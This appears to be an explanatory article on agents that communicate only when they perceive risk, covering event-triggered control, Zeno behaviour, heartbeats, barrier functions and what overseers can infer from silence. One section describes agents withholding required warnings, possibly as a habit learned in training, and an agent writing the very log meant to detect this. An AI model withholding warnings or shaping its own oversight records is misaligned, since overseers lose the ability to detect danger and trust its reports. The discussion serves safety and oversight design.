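# Agents that communicate only when they perceive risk: safety guarantees, withheld warnings and oversight

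## What it means to communicate only under perceived risk

In risk-triggered communication, each machine in a group stays silent until it estimates that danger has passed a set level, then messages the others. Engineers have proposed it for groups of drones, and related arrangements exist among road vehicles, aircraft and teams of AI programs. It saves radio traffic, battery power and attention, but safety then depends on a warning going out at the right moment, and anyone who supervises the machines by reading their messages has very few messages to read.

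For example, suppose each of two robots in a warehouse knows its own position, but knows the other's only from the last message it received. They could exchange positions ten times a second, but nearly all of those messages would only show that they are far apart. So each robot sends its position only when it calculates that a collision is likely.

Both robots are *agents*, meaning machines or programs that take in information and choose their own actions. A robot decides whether to send a message now by checking a condition called its *trigger rule*. It sends the message when its estimate of the danger reaches a level called the *threshold*. In this setting, a robot "perceives" risk when its estimate is at or above the threshold, even if the estimate is wrong.

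Book and Bradley (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Pursuit with Preemptive Communication via Reachability-Based Control Barrier Functions*, simulated drones that communicate only when they perceive risk. Each drone computes a risk score between 0 and 1 for every teammate. The score rises when the two drones are close or moving closer, and as the teammate's information about the sender gets older. When the score reaches 0.4, the drone sends that teammate its current state. A lower threshold would mean more messages and more caution.

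When agents don't communicate, their information about each other goes out of date because they keep moving. *Staleness* is the time since an agent last received another agent's state. In *Where Delay Compensation Belongs in a Decentralized Mean-Field-Game Swarm* (2026), a paper on drone swarms, the error that staleness adds is at most the relative speed of the two drones multiplied by the staleness. In the paper's set-up, a collision requires a position error of more than 40 centimetres. If two drones approach each other at a relative speed of 2 metres per second, the error can reach 40 centimetres in 0.2 seconds.

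To limit staleness, designers add a *heartbeat*, a message that an agent sends after a maximum interval whether or not there is risk. A missing heartbeat is also a sign of a fault. Book and Bradley set the interval at five seconds, which they took from real deployments as the longest they would risk waiting to identify a lost drone.

The last role is the *overseer*, the person or system that watches the agents and can intervene. In the warehouse, this might be a safety officer with a stop button and a screen listing every message the robots send.

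### Four ways to time a message

The oldest arrangement is a timetable, in which messages are sent at fixed times. Kopetz and Grünsteidl (1994), in *TTP*, explain it with the lifts in a tall building. A time-triggered controller scans all the call buttons once a second and then draws up a new plan. An event-triggered controller is interrupted by each push of a button and decides at once which lift to send, so it responds faster when calls are rare. With a timetable, however, the receiver can detect a missing message as soon as its due time has passed, which matters a great deal for oversight.

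A robot can also send a message whenever its own state has changed by more than a fixed amount since its last one. This is the usual form of *event-triggered control*, in which measurements or commands go out when a condition holds rather than at fixed times. Such a rule does not depend on who needs the information, so a robot circling alone in an empty corner keeps sending messages, while a parked robot sends none even as another heads toward it.

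Under risk-triggered communication, an agent sends a message when it perceives that it may collide with another agent or that the other may know too little about it, rather than when its own state has changed. This is also a kind of event-triggering, but Book and Bradley reserve that name for the own-state rule, against which they tested theirs. In tests with eight drones chasing eight targets for about fifteen seconds, drones that shared their state at every time step sent 8,536 messages on average. A fixed schedule of five messages a second used 3,184, and one message a second used 818. The own-state rule used 1,356, more than the slower schedule, presumably because a drone in pursuit changes its state all the time. The risk rule used 260, and none of these schemes produced a collision. Much of that 260 comes from the heartbeat of one message every five seconds for each sender-and-receiver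 pair, which amounts to about 170 messages across the 56 pairs.

In a *self-triggered* scheme, the agent uses a model of the situation to compute when it will next need to send a message, and does not check again until then. *Wireless Network Design for Control Systems* (2017), a survey, calls this proactive and event-triggering reactive. Because the times are known beforehand, engineers can schedule the radio channel around them. But the computed interval has to be short enough for the worst case, so self-triggered agents send more messages than event-triggered ones need to, as *Lyapunov Event-triggered Stabilization with a Known Convergence Rate* (2018) notes. Event-triggered agents, however, must monitor their condition constantly and may use the channel at any moment.

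Self-triggering often comes with a change in who starts the exchange. *Event-Triggered Communication and Control of Networked Systems for Multi-Agent Consensus* (Nowzari, Garcia and Cortés, 2017) distinguishes *pushing* information, where an agent sends its state unasked, from *pulling* it, where an agent asks its neighbours for theirs. Risk-triggered warnings are pushes, so a receiver that cannot also pull depends entirely on the sender's estimate of the danger.

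### What silence saves

Every message uses storage, computation, energy and bandwidth (Goren and Moses, 2018, *Silence*). For example, when drones share bandwidth by taking turns on one channel, each extra drone lengthens the wait between turns, so the information they all receive is older. Sending fewer messages can therefore make the remaining ones more timely.

Saving power is a weaker argument for communicating only under perceived risk than it looks. In *The Wireless Control Bus*, Trobinger, de Albuquerque Gleizer and colleagues (2021) ran event-triggered control over a real wireless network connected to a simulated water system. Compared with control on a fixed timetable, the number of samples fell by more than 89 percent, but the time the radios were on fell by only a little more than 62 percent. Radio time fell less because a radio that may receive an unscheduled message has to listen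 for it, and listening uses energy as well as sending.

The computing and attention that event-triggering requires depend on how often events occur. Nowzari and colleagues attribute the revival of event-triggering partly to small battery-powered devices, which have little processing capacity to spare. Yet in the lift example, the event-triggered controller does more work than the timetable at rush hour, because every button push interrupts it. Frequent warnings should burden a person in the same way, since an overseer can study one warning a day but not one a second.

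Trobinger and colleagues point out that the sensors must evaluate the trigger themselves, because if the central controller did it, the sensors would have to report to it all the time and the saving in communication would vanish. This complicates oversight, because the data that would show whether an agent's silence was justified stay with that agent.

### Stability, safety and the spacing of messages

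Engineers want agents like these to be both stable and safe. A system is *stable* if it returns to, or stays near, a desired state, as a marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after a push. In control theory, a system is *safe* if, having started in a permitted set of states, it never leaves that set, though it may move freely within it. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) connects these properties to a distinction in computer science between requiring that bad things do not happen and requiring that good things eventually happen. Safety is the first requirement, which Leslie Lamport introduced for computer programs in 1977, and stability is a case of the second.

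A system can have either property without the other. Two robots may collide on the way to their loading bays and still both settle there, or they may avoid colliding but never arrive.

A trigger rule can also fail by demanding too many messages. *Zeno behaviour* means infinitely many triggered messages within a finite time. Similarly, if each bounce of a dropped ball were shorter than the last by the same proportion, the ball would bounce infinitely many times and still come to rest at a definite moment. In an example from Nowzari and colleagues, the gaps between messages are 1 second, then a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, so all the messages fall within about 1.65 seconds. The mathematical analysis of the system is not valid beyond that point, so any guarantee of stability or safety ends there too.

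A rule can avoid Zeno behaviour and still be unusable. If the gaps between messages are 1 second, a half, a third, a quarter and so on, only finitely many messages are sent in any finite time, but the gaps eventually become too short for any radio. Hardware needs a *minimum inter-event time*, a fixed positive time that always separates any two successive triggered messages. Pedestrian crossings often have one, so that after the lights have changed, pressing the button again does nothing until a set time has passed. Kopetz and Bauer observe in *The Time-Triggered Architecture* that without such a minimum, both the observer and the communication system would have to be infinitely fast. An agent that checks its rule only at regular ticks gets the minimum automatically, but a danger that arises between two ticks cannot trigger a message until the next one.

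### Four reasons for silence

Suppose the safety officer's screen has shown nothing for three seconds. Perhaps the robots are far apart and there is no danger, in which case the designers wanted silence.

There may be danger that the robot does not perceive. If a sensor is faulty, the other robot's recorded position is out of date, or the threshold is set too high, the risk score will stay below the level needed to send a message.

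A robot may also have sent a warning that the network lost. In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (2026), robots broadcast the regions they could soon reach, but each robot received on average only about 60 percent of the messages it should have. When a message fails to arrive, the receiver detects no potential collision at that moment. Repetition compensates for these losses, since five messages before the moment of impact give a 99 percent chance that the robots at risk can communicate. Agents that communicate rarely have fewer chances to repeat a message, so each loss may matter more.

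Finally, the robot may have *withheld* the warning. Withholding means not sending a message that the trigger rule or the instructions call for, whatever the cause. It doesn't require a motive, so a programming error counts, as does a habit learned in training because messages were penalised. For the warehouse robots, withholding is clearly distinct from failing to perceive, because someone wrote the rule down and can check whether the score reached the threshold. The distinction is less clear when the rule itself was learned in training, because there may be no written threshold to compare with the behaviour.

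*Null Messages, Information and Coordination* (2022) takes up another of Lamport's ideas, that not sending a message can convey information when agents have clocks and messages arrive within a known time. Goren and Moses turned this into rules. If a reliable sender is certain to send a message whenever a condition does not hold, and nothing arrives by the deadline, the receiver may conclude that the condition holds. If the sender can fail, the receiver may conclude only that the condition holds or that something has broken.

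Their formal version requires the sender to send a message whenever it does not *know* that all is well. A risk-triggered agent follows a weaker rule, because it sends only when its estimate of danger is high enough. Even if the network is perfect and the agent always obeys its rule, silence shows only that the estimate stayed below the threshold, not that there was no danger.

Goren and Moses call two courses of events *indistinguishable* to an agent if they leave it in the same state, with the same messages received at the same times. An overseer who sees only messages cannot distinguish the four reasons for silence in this sense. The screen is blank in each case, so the officer has no reason to press the stop button in one case and not another. A heartbeat narrows the possibilities somewhat, because it soon reveals a dead robot or a dead link. But it does not reveal a single warning lost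 between two beats, and a robot that misjudges a risk or withholds a warning can still keep up its heartbeat. The five seconds between beats are also long enough for two of Book and Bradley's drones, which fly at up to 2 metres per second, to close a 20-metre gap head-on.

No established theory covers the whole problem, which involves three questions. The first is when agents that communicate only under perceived risk stay safe. Control theory answers part of this with proofs about how messages must be timed, but the proofs assume that an agent sends a message whenever its rule requires one. The second is whether agents can learn to withhold warnings, which has been studied in experiments on trained agents and language models. The third is what an overseer must log to detect withheld warnings. A list of messages is not enough, because a withheld warning leaves no message. The obvious candidate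 is a *trigger record*, a log entry for each check of the trigger rule, including checks after which the agent sent nothing. In the simplest design, however, the agent suspected of withholding warnings writes this record itself.

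## A feedback loop and a network of agents that send only when needed

The theory of sending only when needed starts with a single feedback loop. A sensor measures the state of a machine, and a controller steers the machine using the last value the sensor sent. Between messages, the controller keeps giving the same command while the machine's state changes. The command fits the true state worse as time passes, and eventually it does more harm than good. The sensor's trigger rule has to make it send a new value before then.

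The best-known rule comes from a 2007 paper by the control theorist Paulo Tabuada, and Nowzari and colleagues set out its logic in general form. The designer starts with a controller proven to work if the sensor sends its measurements continuously. The proof uses a *Lyapunov function*, a measure of distance from the goal that is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, and that falls as long as the controller works. The energy of a marble rolling in a bowl with friction is one such measure.

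Now suppose the controller has only an old value. The *error* is the difference between the last value sent and the current one. The rate of change of the Lyapunov function then has two parts. The first is negative and comes from the controller as designed. The second may be positive, but its size is at most proportional to the error. Just after a message the error is zero, so the function falls. As the error grows, the second part could become as large as the first. Under Tabuada's rule, the sensor sends a message when the error reaches a set fraction of the state, and the designer picks a fraction small enough that the first part always stays larger than the second. The function then keeps falling, which makes the system stable.

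Because the threshold is a fraction of the state, the error the sensor allows before sending a message shrinks as the machine nears the goal. Messages need not bunch up there, because the machine also moves more slowly. If its speed shrinks at least in proportion to the distance left, the ratio of error to state takes at least some fixed time, called a minimum inter-event time, to climb from zero to the threshold, wherever the machine is.

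### The rule with numbers

A simple example is a machine whose state is a single number x, which a controller tries to bring to zero. The state changes at the rate dx/dt = x + u, where u is the controller's command. Without a command, any nonzero state moves away from zero, doubling every 0.69 time units. The controller sets u to −2 times the last value of x sent to it. With continuous messages, dx/dt would equal −x and the state would shrink smoothly towards zero.

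Let the Lyapunov function be x². Its rate of change is 2x times dx/dt, which works out as

−2x² − 4x × error.

The second term is at most 4 times the size of the state times the size of the error, so it cannot outweigh the first while the error is less than half the size of the state. Triggering when the error reaches a quarter of the size of the state leaves a margin, so x² falls at a rate of at least x².

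To find when the messages go out, suppose the sensor sends the value x₀ at time 0. The command stays at −2x₀, and the solution of the equation is

x(t) = x₀ (2 − exp t).

The error is therefore x₀ (exp t − 1), and it reaches a quarter of the state when

exp t − 1 = 0.25 × (2 − exp t).

This gives exp t = 1.2, so the next message is due after ln 1.2 ≈ 0.18 time units. The state is then x₀(2 − 1.2) = 0.8x₀.

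The time between messages does not depend on the starting value. It is always 0.18 time units, and the state shrinks by a fifth from each message to the next: 1, 0.8, 0.64, 0.512 and so on. After 21 further messages, or 3.8 time units, less than one percent of the original distance is left.

In this example the rule sends no fewer messages than a timetable, since a sensor that sent every 0.18 time units would behave identically. The rule saves messages when the gaps between them vary, as they do when a machine has several interacting quantities or when there are several agents.

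In the same solution, if the next message never comes, the old command pushes the state down to zero at 0.69 time units and then past it. At 1.10 time units, about six normal gaps, the state is as far from zero as it was at the last message, but on the other side, and its distance from zero keeps growing without limit. The stability proof does not cover this case because it assumes that the sensor follows its trigger rule.

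The proof also depends on how the machine's speed varies close to the goal. The University of Notre Dame's *Event-Triggered Embedded Control* describes a single loop whose messages bunch up without limit because its equation is not *Lipschitz* at zero. An equation is Lipschitz if a small change in the state changes the speed by at most a fixed multiple of that change. A square root violates this condition at zero. Suppose, for example, that dx/dt = u and that u is minus the square root of the last value sent. With the same trigger at a quarter of the state, the state again shrinks by a fifth between messages, but the time between them is now 0.2 times the square root of the last value sent. Starting from 1, the gaps are 0.2, 0.179, 0.16 and so on, each about a tenth shorter than the one before. Infinitely many messages fall within 1.9 time units, so Zeno behaviour can occur even in a system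 with only one sensor.

### Many agents seeking agreement

With several agents, the standard test problem is *consensus*. Each agent starts with its own number, such as a position, temperature reading or clock setting, and all the agents should end up at the average. Each agent exchanges messages with only some of the others, its *neighbours*, and changes its number at a rate equal to the sum of the differences between its neighbours' numbers and its own. When each pair of neighbours uses the same two values to calculate their difference, they change each other's numbers by equal and opposite amounts, so the average stays the same. If the numbers are robots' positions, agreement sends every robot to the same spot, so consensus is a stability goal that does not include avoiding collisions.

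Dimarogonas, Frazzoli and Johansson adapted Tabuada's rule to this problem in 2012. Their Lyapunov function adds up the squared differences across all the links in the network. Nowzari and colleagues present two versions of the rule, and comparing them shows what a group loses when no agent can see the whole network.

In the centralised version, one controller knows every agent's state. It updates all the commands together whenever the total error reaches a set fraction of the total disagreement. Here the argument from the single loop carries over, and the minimum inter-event time is

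σ / (‖L‖ (1 + σ)).

The designer chooses σ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much error to tolerate. ‖L‖ is computed from the map of which agents are linked, and it is larger when agents have more neighbours. For three agents all linked to each other, ‖L‖ is 3, so if σ is 0.5, the controller never has to act twice within about 0.11 time units.

In the distributed version, each agent decides when to act by comparing its error with its disagreement, which is the sum of the differences between its number and its neighbours' numbers. In a ring, where each agent has two neighbours, the loosest permitted rule lets an agent's error grow to just under a quarter of its disagreement before it must act.

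The 2012 rule reduced how often an agent changed its command, but over a wireless link it still required continuous messages, because an agent must know its neighbours' true states at every moment to calculate its disagreement exactly. In 2013, Garcia and several co-authors removed this requirement by having each agent use the last values its neighbours sent, so that the trigger also decides when to broadcast. Neither form of the distributed rule excludes Zeno behaviour.

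### How a partial view lets messages pile up

For the central controller, total disagreement is zero only when all agents agree, but a single agent's disagreement can be zero much earlier. For example, if an agent is at 5 and its neighbours are at 4 and 6, the two differences cancel, even if the rest of the network is still far from agreement. The agent's threshold is then zero, so any error reaches the threshold. Nowzari and colleagues explain that when a neighbour starts to move, this agent should start moving at once too, and under the rule it could do so only by updating its command continuously.

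Trouble also arises when the disagreement is small but not zero. Suppose an agent in the ring has a true disagreement of 0.001, but its neighbours' last messages are out of date, so its command moves it at a speed of 0.1. If the disagreement stays about the same, the error reaches a quarter of the disagreement after 0.0025 time units. With a disagreement of 0.00001, the gap between messages is a hundred times shorter, and smaller disagreements can make it shorter than any fixed time.

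Dimarogonas, Frazzoli and Johansson proved that at any moment at least one agent has a positive gap before its next event. Their proof does not rule out Zeno behaviour, in which another agent has infinitely many events in a finite time. Nowzari and colleagues therefore state only that the agents reach the average in every run without Zeno behaviour. They add that this difficulty is typical when agents decide separately on partial information, not only in consensus problems.

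Shrinking gaps between messages amount to Zeno behaviour only if their sum is finite. Gaps of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 seconds and so on add up to 1 second. The twentieth message comes within a millionth of a second of that limit, and infinitely many more are due before it. Gaps of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 seconds and so on have an infinite sum, but the first ten seconds still contain about 12,000 messages and the first twenty about 272 million. A proof that excludes only Zeno behaviour does not rule out this second sequence, which no radio could keep up with.

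### A constant or a decaying threshold

The simplest repair is to add a constant to the threshold. The threshold is then never zero, so the error always takes some time to reach it. The drawback is that agents that nearly agree stop sending before they agree exactly.

How much disagreement remains depends heavily on the network's shape. Nowzari and colleagues give a bound for a rule in which each agent sends when its error reaches a constant c. The bound is c times ‖L‖ times the square root of the number of agents, divided by the network's *algebraic connectivity*, which is small when the network is stretched out and easy to cut in two. For ten agents all linked to each other, the bound is 3.2 times c. For ten agents in a line, each linked only to the next, it is 126 times c. If robots in such a line ignore errors of up to one centimetre, their combined distance from agreement may be as much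 as 1.26 metres. These are worst cases, and a real line may do much better.

Marchand, Andrieu and colleagues (2022), in *Distributed Event-Triggered Leader-Follower Consensus of Nonlinear Multi-Agent Systems*, compare thresholds with and without a constant in a system where several followers must match a leader. Every agent runs a model that predicts its neighbours between messages. It also runs a copy of the prediction its neighbours are making about it, and sends a message when it departs too far from that prediction. Without a constant in the threshold, the followers approach the leader exponentially fast, but the proof does not exclude Zeno behaviour. With a constant, there is a minimum time between each agent's messages, but agreement is only approximate.

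The paper's simulation shows how weak the second guarantee can be. The constant was deliberately set high, at 20, to make the leftover error visible. With the other settings used, the formula guarantees only that the five agents will end up within about 24 units of agreement, yet they started less than 2 units from it. A smaller constant gives a tighter bound but shorter guaranteed gaps. The simulations also advanced in steps of a hundredth of a second, so they could not have shown Zeno behaviour under either rule.

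Another repair is a threshold that starts large and decays with time. Seyboth, Dimarogonas and Johansson (2013), in *Event-based broadcasting for multi-agent average consensus*, studied thresholds that depend only on time. If the threshold decays exponentially to zero, the agents reach exact agreement, and there is no Zeno behaviour if the decay is slower than a rate set by the network's algebraic connectivity. Algebraic connectivity depends on the whole network, so an agent that knows only its neighbours cannot easily work it out.

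Papers disagree about how strong this guarantee is. Seyboth and colleagues report that a positive constant bounds the gaps between messages from below, while Nowzari and colleagues list the same rule as having no positive minimum inter-event time. This is probably because the constant depends on how far apart the agents start. If the threshold begins at 1 and an agent's initial disagreement is 1,000, the agent moves at speed 1,000 and must send its next message within about 0.001 time units. Each starting arrangement has its own minimum gap, but no single minimum covers them all, so a radio with a fixed maximum sending rate could be too slow for some arrangements.

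A decaying threshold also handles late disturbances badly, because agents must then send messages very often. If the threshold is exp(−0.1t), it falls to 0.000045 after 100 time units. If a disturbance then pushes an agent one unit away from a single neighbour, the agent starts moving back at speed 1 and must send a message every 0.000045 time units.

### Forced waiting times

A designer can also forbid an agent to send again until a set time has passed. Whether this does harm depends on how the wait compares with the gaps the system needs between messages. In the scalar example, a wait of up to 0.18 time units changes nothing, because no message would have been due. If the sensor waits a longer time T between messages, the state is multiplied by 2 − exp T from one message to the next. For waits of less than 1.10 time units, this factor has a magnitude below 1, so the state still shrinks,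 though it may alternate in sign. For longer waits, the state grows.

In a network, an agent cannot easily tell which waits are harmless. In *Robust Dynamic Event-Triggered Coordination With a Designable Minimum Inter-Event Time*, Berneburg and Nowzari (2019) observe that designs that add a waiting time to an existing trigger rule generally give up exact agreement. While an agent waits, its error can pass the threshold, and the Lyapunov function may stop falling.

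Exact agreement survives if all agents check their rules at the same regular ticks and the ticks are close enough together. One condition, which Nowzari and colleagues quote from earlier work by Nowzari and Cortés, is

σ + 4hn² < 1,

where h is the time between ticks, n is the number of neighbours of the best-connected agent, and σ is again the tolerance. With σ at one half and at most two neighbours each, the agents have to check about every 0.03 time units. With ten neighbours, they have to check every 0.00125. The minimum inter-event time is then h, but every agent needs the same clock, and someone has to know how many neighbours the busiest agent has.

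### A trigger with a memory

Berneburg and Nowzari's own repair gives each agent an internal number that works like an account balance. The agent sends a message when the balance reaches zero and its state differs from the last value it sent. The balance rises at a rate of σ times the sum of the squared differences between the agent's last-sent value and those of its neighbours, and falls at twice the agent's speed times the distance the agent has moved since its last message. The Lyapunov function is the group's squared distance from the average plus all the balances, and with these rates it never increases.

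Suppose an agent has just sent a message, its balance is zero, and its neighbours stay silent. It moves at a constant speed, so after a time t its balance is

σ × (sum of squared differences) × t − (speed)² × t².

If an agent's two neighbours are both one unit above it, the squares add up to 2 and the speed is 2, so the balance returns to zero at σ/2. If one neighbour is one unit above it and the other half a unit below, the squares add up to 1.25 but the speed is only 0.5, so the balance lasts until 5σ. It lasts longer because differences of opposite sign offset each other in the speed, while their squares still add up. An agent between its neighbours can therefore stay silent for a long time, whereas under the 2012 rule it might have to update continuously.

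The memory matters because neighbours also send messages. If the threshold depends only on last-sent values, a neighbour's message can lower it below the error the agent has already built up, and the agent has to reply at once. With the memory, a new message changes how fast the balance rises or falls but doesn't immediately change the balance. Berneburg and Nowzari prove that, whatever the neighbours send, the time between an agent's messages is at least σ divided by the total weight of its links. If every link has weight 1, that total is the number of neighbours.

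Each agent can set its own σ anywhere between 0 and 1 without knowing the rest of the network. A larger σ means fewer messages and slower agreement. With two neighbours, the guaranteed gap can approach half a time unit but never exceed it. If an agent's hardware is slower than that, the designer has to reduce the weights so that the agent responds less strongly to its neighbours.

A designer can easily set σ too low, as the paper's simulation does for two of its five agents. Their hardware needs 0.25 time units between actions, but a σ of 0.4 with a link weight of 2 guarantees only 0.2. A σ of 0.5 would have been enough.

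Another gap in the method is that the main theorem proves only that the *last-sent values* come to agree. Suppose two robots have both reported position 3, but one of them has since moved to 3.2. Each computes its command from the reported positions, which are equal, so both stop. The balance of the robot at 3.2 then stays constant, and if that balance is above zero, the robot never sends again. An overseer who relied on the messages would think the robots agreed when they were actually 0.2 apart.

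Berneburg and Nowzari close this gap by setting a maximum time between messages, which is in effect a heartbeat for any agent that has moved since it last reported. Nowzari and colleagues describe a closely related version with the maximum built in. The internal number starts at 1 after each message and falls at a rate of at least 1, so no agent is silent for longer than one time unit. For an agent with two neighbours, the time between messages is then between about 0.19 and 1 time unit.

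### Small disturbances

All these guarantees assume that the agents move exactly as the equations describe. Real machines are subject to wind, friction and sensor noise, and even an arbitrarily small disturbance can eliminate a minimum inter-event time that holds in the ideal system. Berneburg and Nowzari cite earlier work by Borgers and Heemels for this point.

In the scalar example, adding a constant push of 0.1 gives dx/dt = x + u + 0.1. If the last value sent was 0.001, the push moves the state far more than the command does, while the threshold is still only a quarter of a very small state. The next message is then due after about 0.0034 time units instead of 0.18. If the last value was 0.00001, the gap is about 0.00003. The proof of the minimum gap relied on the machine slowing down as it neared the goal, but the push doesn't weaken there. Any threshold that shrinks to zero somewhere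 can have the same problem, including one that does so at the edge of a danger zone.

Adding a constant to the threshold helps here, because a bounded disturbance then needs some time to produce an error that large. Berneburg and Nowzari's agents can instead wait until the guaranteed gap has passed before checking their rule. This changes nothing without disturbances, since the rule could not trigger a message sooner anyway, and it preserves the gap when disturbances occur. It does not preserve exact agreement. If independent random noise acts on every agent, their average drifts randomly, with a variance that grows in proportion to time and shrinks with the number of agents.

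Late detection is a separate danger. An agent that checks its rule only at intervals may notice slightly late that a message is due, and Berneburg and Nowzari's original rule then no longer guarantees that even the last-sent values will come together. Under their modified rule, the agent sends as soon as the balance *could* run out before the next check. If an agent may be up to 0.1 time units late, its guaranteed gap falls by 0.1, for example from 0.45 to 0.35. This works only if the designer knows the longest possible delay in advance and the agent then sends immediately.

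## Why a trigger near the edge of danger can demand unlimited messages

Tabuada's rule works because a machine slows down as it nears its goal. A machine near a safety limit need not slow down. For example, a robot may drive at full speed alongside a painted line, two centimetres from it, that it must not cross. *Safety-Critical Event Triggered Control via Input-to-State Safe Barrier Functions* (Taylor, Ong and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a trigger rule built for stability is applied to a safety limit. The system stays safe in theory, but the rule eventually requires messages faster than any device can send them.

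### Barrier functions and errors

To prove safety, engineers use a *barrier function*, usually written h, which is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge. For a robot that must not touch a wall, h can be its distance from the wall in metres. The simplest condition for safety is

dh/dt ≥ −h.

This means h may fall, but never faster than its current value. The robot may approach the wall at up to 2 metres per second when it is 2 metres away, and at up to 10 centimetres per second when it is 10 centimetres away. The distance then never reaches zero. Unlike a Lyapunov function, h may rise and fall inside the safe set.

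The condition is harder to meet when the controller has only the last value sent to it. The right-hand side is then −h minus a term that grows with the error, so h may fall below zero. Under *input-to-state safety*, h cannot fall far below zero, because a bounded error enlarges the safe set by only a bounded amount.

*Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (Kolathaya and Ames, 2018) gives an example in which a number x must not exceed 2, so h = 2 − x. The controller makes x change at the rate 2 − x, so x approaches 2 from below and never passes it. If a constant disturbance adds 0.1 to the rate, x approaches 2.1 instead, and the set that x cannot leave now ends at 2.1. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) applies the idea to much more complicated machines.

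### Carrying the stability trigger over

The obvious way to adapt Tabuada's rule to safety is to replace the distance from the goal with h, so that a sensor sends a message when the effect of the error on h reaches a set fraction σ of h. Until then,

dh/dt ≥ −(1 + σ)h.

With σ at 0.5, h may fall at a rate of up to 1.5 times its own value. It still never reaches zero, so the system is safe.

Outside the safe set, h is negative, which makes the threshold negative too, and the size of an error can never be below a negative number. Taylor and colleagues therefore use the absolute value of h, so a system that starts slightly outside the set still returns to it, though more slowly than with continuous messages.

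### A point circling inside a disc

Their counterexample is a point that must stay within distance 1 of a centre. Left alone, it circles the centre at one radian per time unit. The barrier function is

h = 1 − (distance from the centre)²,

and the controller can push the point outwards or inwards. It pushes outwards with a strength of h/2, which makes h fall at a rate of h times the squared distance. The point therefore spirals out towards the edge, ever more slowly, and never reaches it. Pushing a point towards danger may look odd, but the barrier condition permits it, and a real controller often has other reasons to work close to a limit.

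Now suppose the controller knows only the last position sent, and the error is the point's distance from it. The sensor sends a message when

2r³ × error = σ × |h|.

The analysis holds out to a distance r from the centre, where r is slightly above 1. If r is 1.1 and σ is 0.5, the permitted error is about 0.19 times h. Near the edge, the point has almost stopped moving outward but is still circling at a speed of about 1. The error therefore keeps growing at about that speed while the permitted error shrinks towards zero.

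The table gives the approximate time to the next message. Its last column gives the longest time the controller could hold its old command before the point left the disc.

| h at the last message | Gap under the rule | Longest safe wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 1.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 1.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.002 | 1.01 |
| 0.001 | 0.0002 | 1.00 |

As h falls from 0.1 to 0.001, which takes about 4.7 time units, the rule requires roughly 5,300 messages. Over the next 4.6 time units, h falls by another factor of 100 and the rule requires about 530,000 messages.

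Taylor and colleagues prove that the rule has no minimum time between messages. The gaps shrink roughly like 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, whose sum is infinite, so the rule avoids Zeno behaviour (infinitely many messages in a finite time). The mathematical system therefore stays safe for all time, but no real device can carry out the rule for long. A radio that needs 0.01 time units between messages falls behind once h drops to about 0.05, after which the safety proof no longer applies.

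The point can remain in the disc after the proof is lost. If the controller holds its command for a time t, the squared distance becomes (1 − h) exp(ht), where h is the value at the last message. This stays below 1 for at least one time unit, wherever in the disc the point was. Sending one message per time unit would therefore keep this point safe forever, so nearly all the messages the rule requires are unnecessary.

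The rule wastes so many messages because it treats all errors alike. Most of the error here comes from motion around the circle, which does not change the distance from the edge, so the old command remains almost right. The robot beside the painted line has the same problem if its rule measures how far it has moved rather than how much closer it has come to the line.

### Enlarging the safe set

Taylor and colleagues repair the rule by adding a small constant b to h. The new function reaches zero slightly outside the disc, where the squared distance is 1 + b, and at the old edge it still equals b. In the simplest version of the repaired rule, the sensor sends a message when

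2r³ × error = σ × b.

The permitted error is now the same everywhere, and the time between messages is at least

σb / (LF),

where L measures how strongly an error affects h, here 2r³, and F is the highest speed the point can reach. With b at 0.1 and the other settings as before, F is about 1.17 and the guaranteed gap is 0.016 time units. A designer can also permit larger errors deep inside the set. This lengthens typical gaps but not the guaranteed one.

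In return, the proof covers only the larger disc, whose radius is about 5 percent greater. Setting b to 0.01 increases the radius by only 0.5 percent but reduces the guaranteed gap to about 0.0017. Taylor and colleagues simulated the original and repaired rules, and the point stayed inside the original disc under both. The gaps approached zero under the original rule but stayed above the guaranteed minimum under the repaired one.

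If the edge of the disc stands for a wall, the point must not go even 0.5 percent beyond it. The designer then has to start with a smaller disc, so that the enlarged one ends at the wall, and the strip between the two discs goes unused. In the warehouse, this would mean painting the line further from the shelves.

A designer can also keep the original set and change the controller. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proves that an event-triggered rule keeps the original set safe if an adjusted controller maintains a margin. The adjustment has two settings, which can take any positive values. Small values make samples more frequent, while large ones make the controller less robust or require stronger commands.

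### Recent designs for several agents

With several agents, a barrier function often depends on two or more of them. In *Distributed Event-Triggered Distance-Based Formation Control for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), each pair of agents has its own barrier function, the squared distance between them minus the squared minimum distance. Whenever an agent checks its trigger rule, it finds the commands that satisfy the barrier constraints and computes the one closest to what it would otherwise give.

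The number of pairs grows quickly, and so does the computation. Zhuang, Huang and Yang (2026), in *Safe Consensus of Cooperative Manipulation with Hierarchical Event-Triggered Control Barrier Functions*, reduce the computation for robot arms that carry a load together. One arm, the leader, checks the distance to obstacles for the whole group. This relies on every part of every arm staying within a known distance of the leader. They tested the design on two real arms with fixed obstacles and simulated larger groups with moving ones. However, a fault in the leader's check could leave the whole group without a warning.

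In *Verifiably Safe Decentralized Control via Event-Triggered Topology Switching*, Wei, Cheng and colleagues (2026) go further and let agents disconnect from the network, so that they need not even listen. Each agent estimates the state of the whole group and computes an upper bound on the group's estimation error, which is scaled so that the safety proof holds as long as it is at most 1. An agent's bound can grow while it is disconnected, and the agent reconnects when the bound reaches 1. Connected agents disconnect again together once all their bounds have fallen to a lower level, such as 0.2. A bound needs some time to move between the two levels, so there is a positive minimum time between switches.

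This design avoids the problem in the disc example because the error limit is constant throughout the safe set instead of shrinking to zero at the edge. But the barrier condition must hold even at the largest permitted error, and the proof covers only part of the region within the real limits. In a simulation of four linked water tanks, each level had to stay within 2 metres of a reference, but the proof covered only states in which the squares of the four deviations added up to at most 4. This excludes a state in which every tank is 1.5 metres off, even though each tank is within its limit.

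The agents in this simulation were disconnected for about 80 percent of a five-second run, and the tanks stayed within their limits. However, on a scale where 1 is the edge of the proven region, the tanks never went above 0.425, where they started, so the simulation provides no evidence about how the agents behave near the edge.

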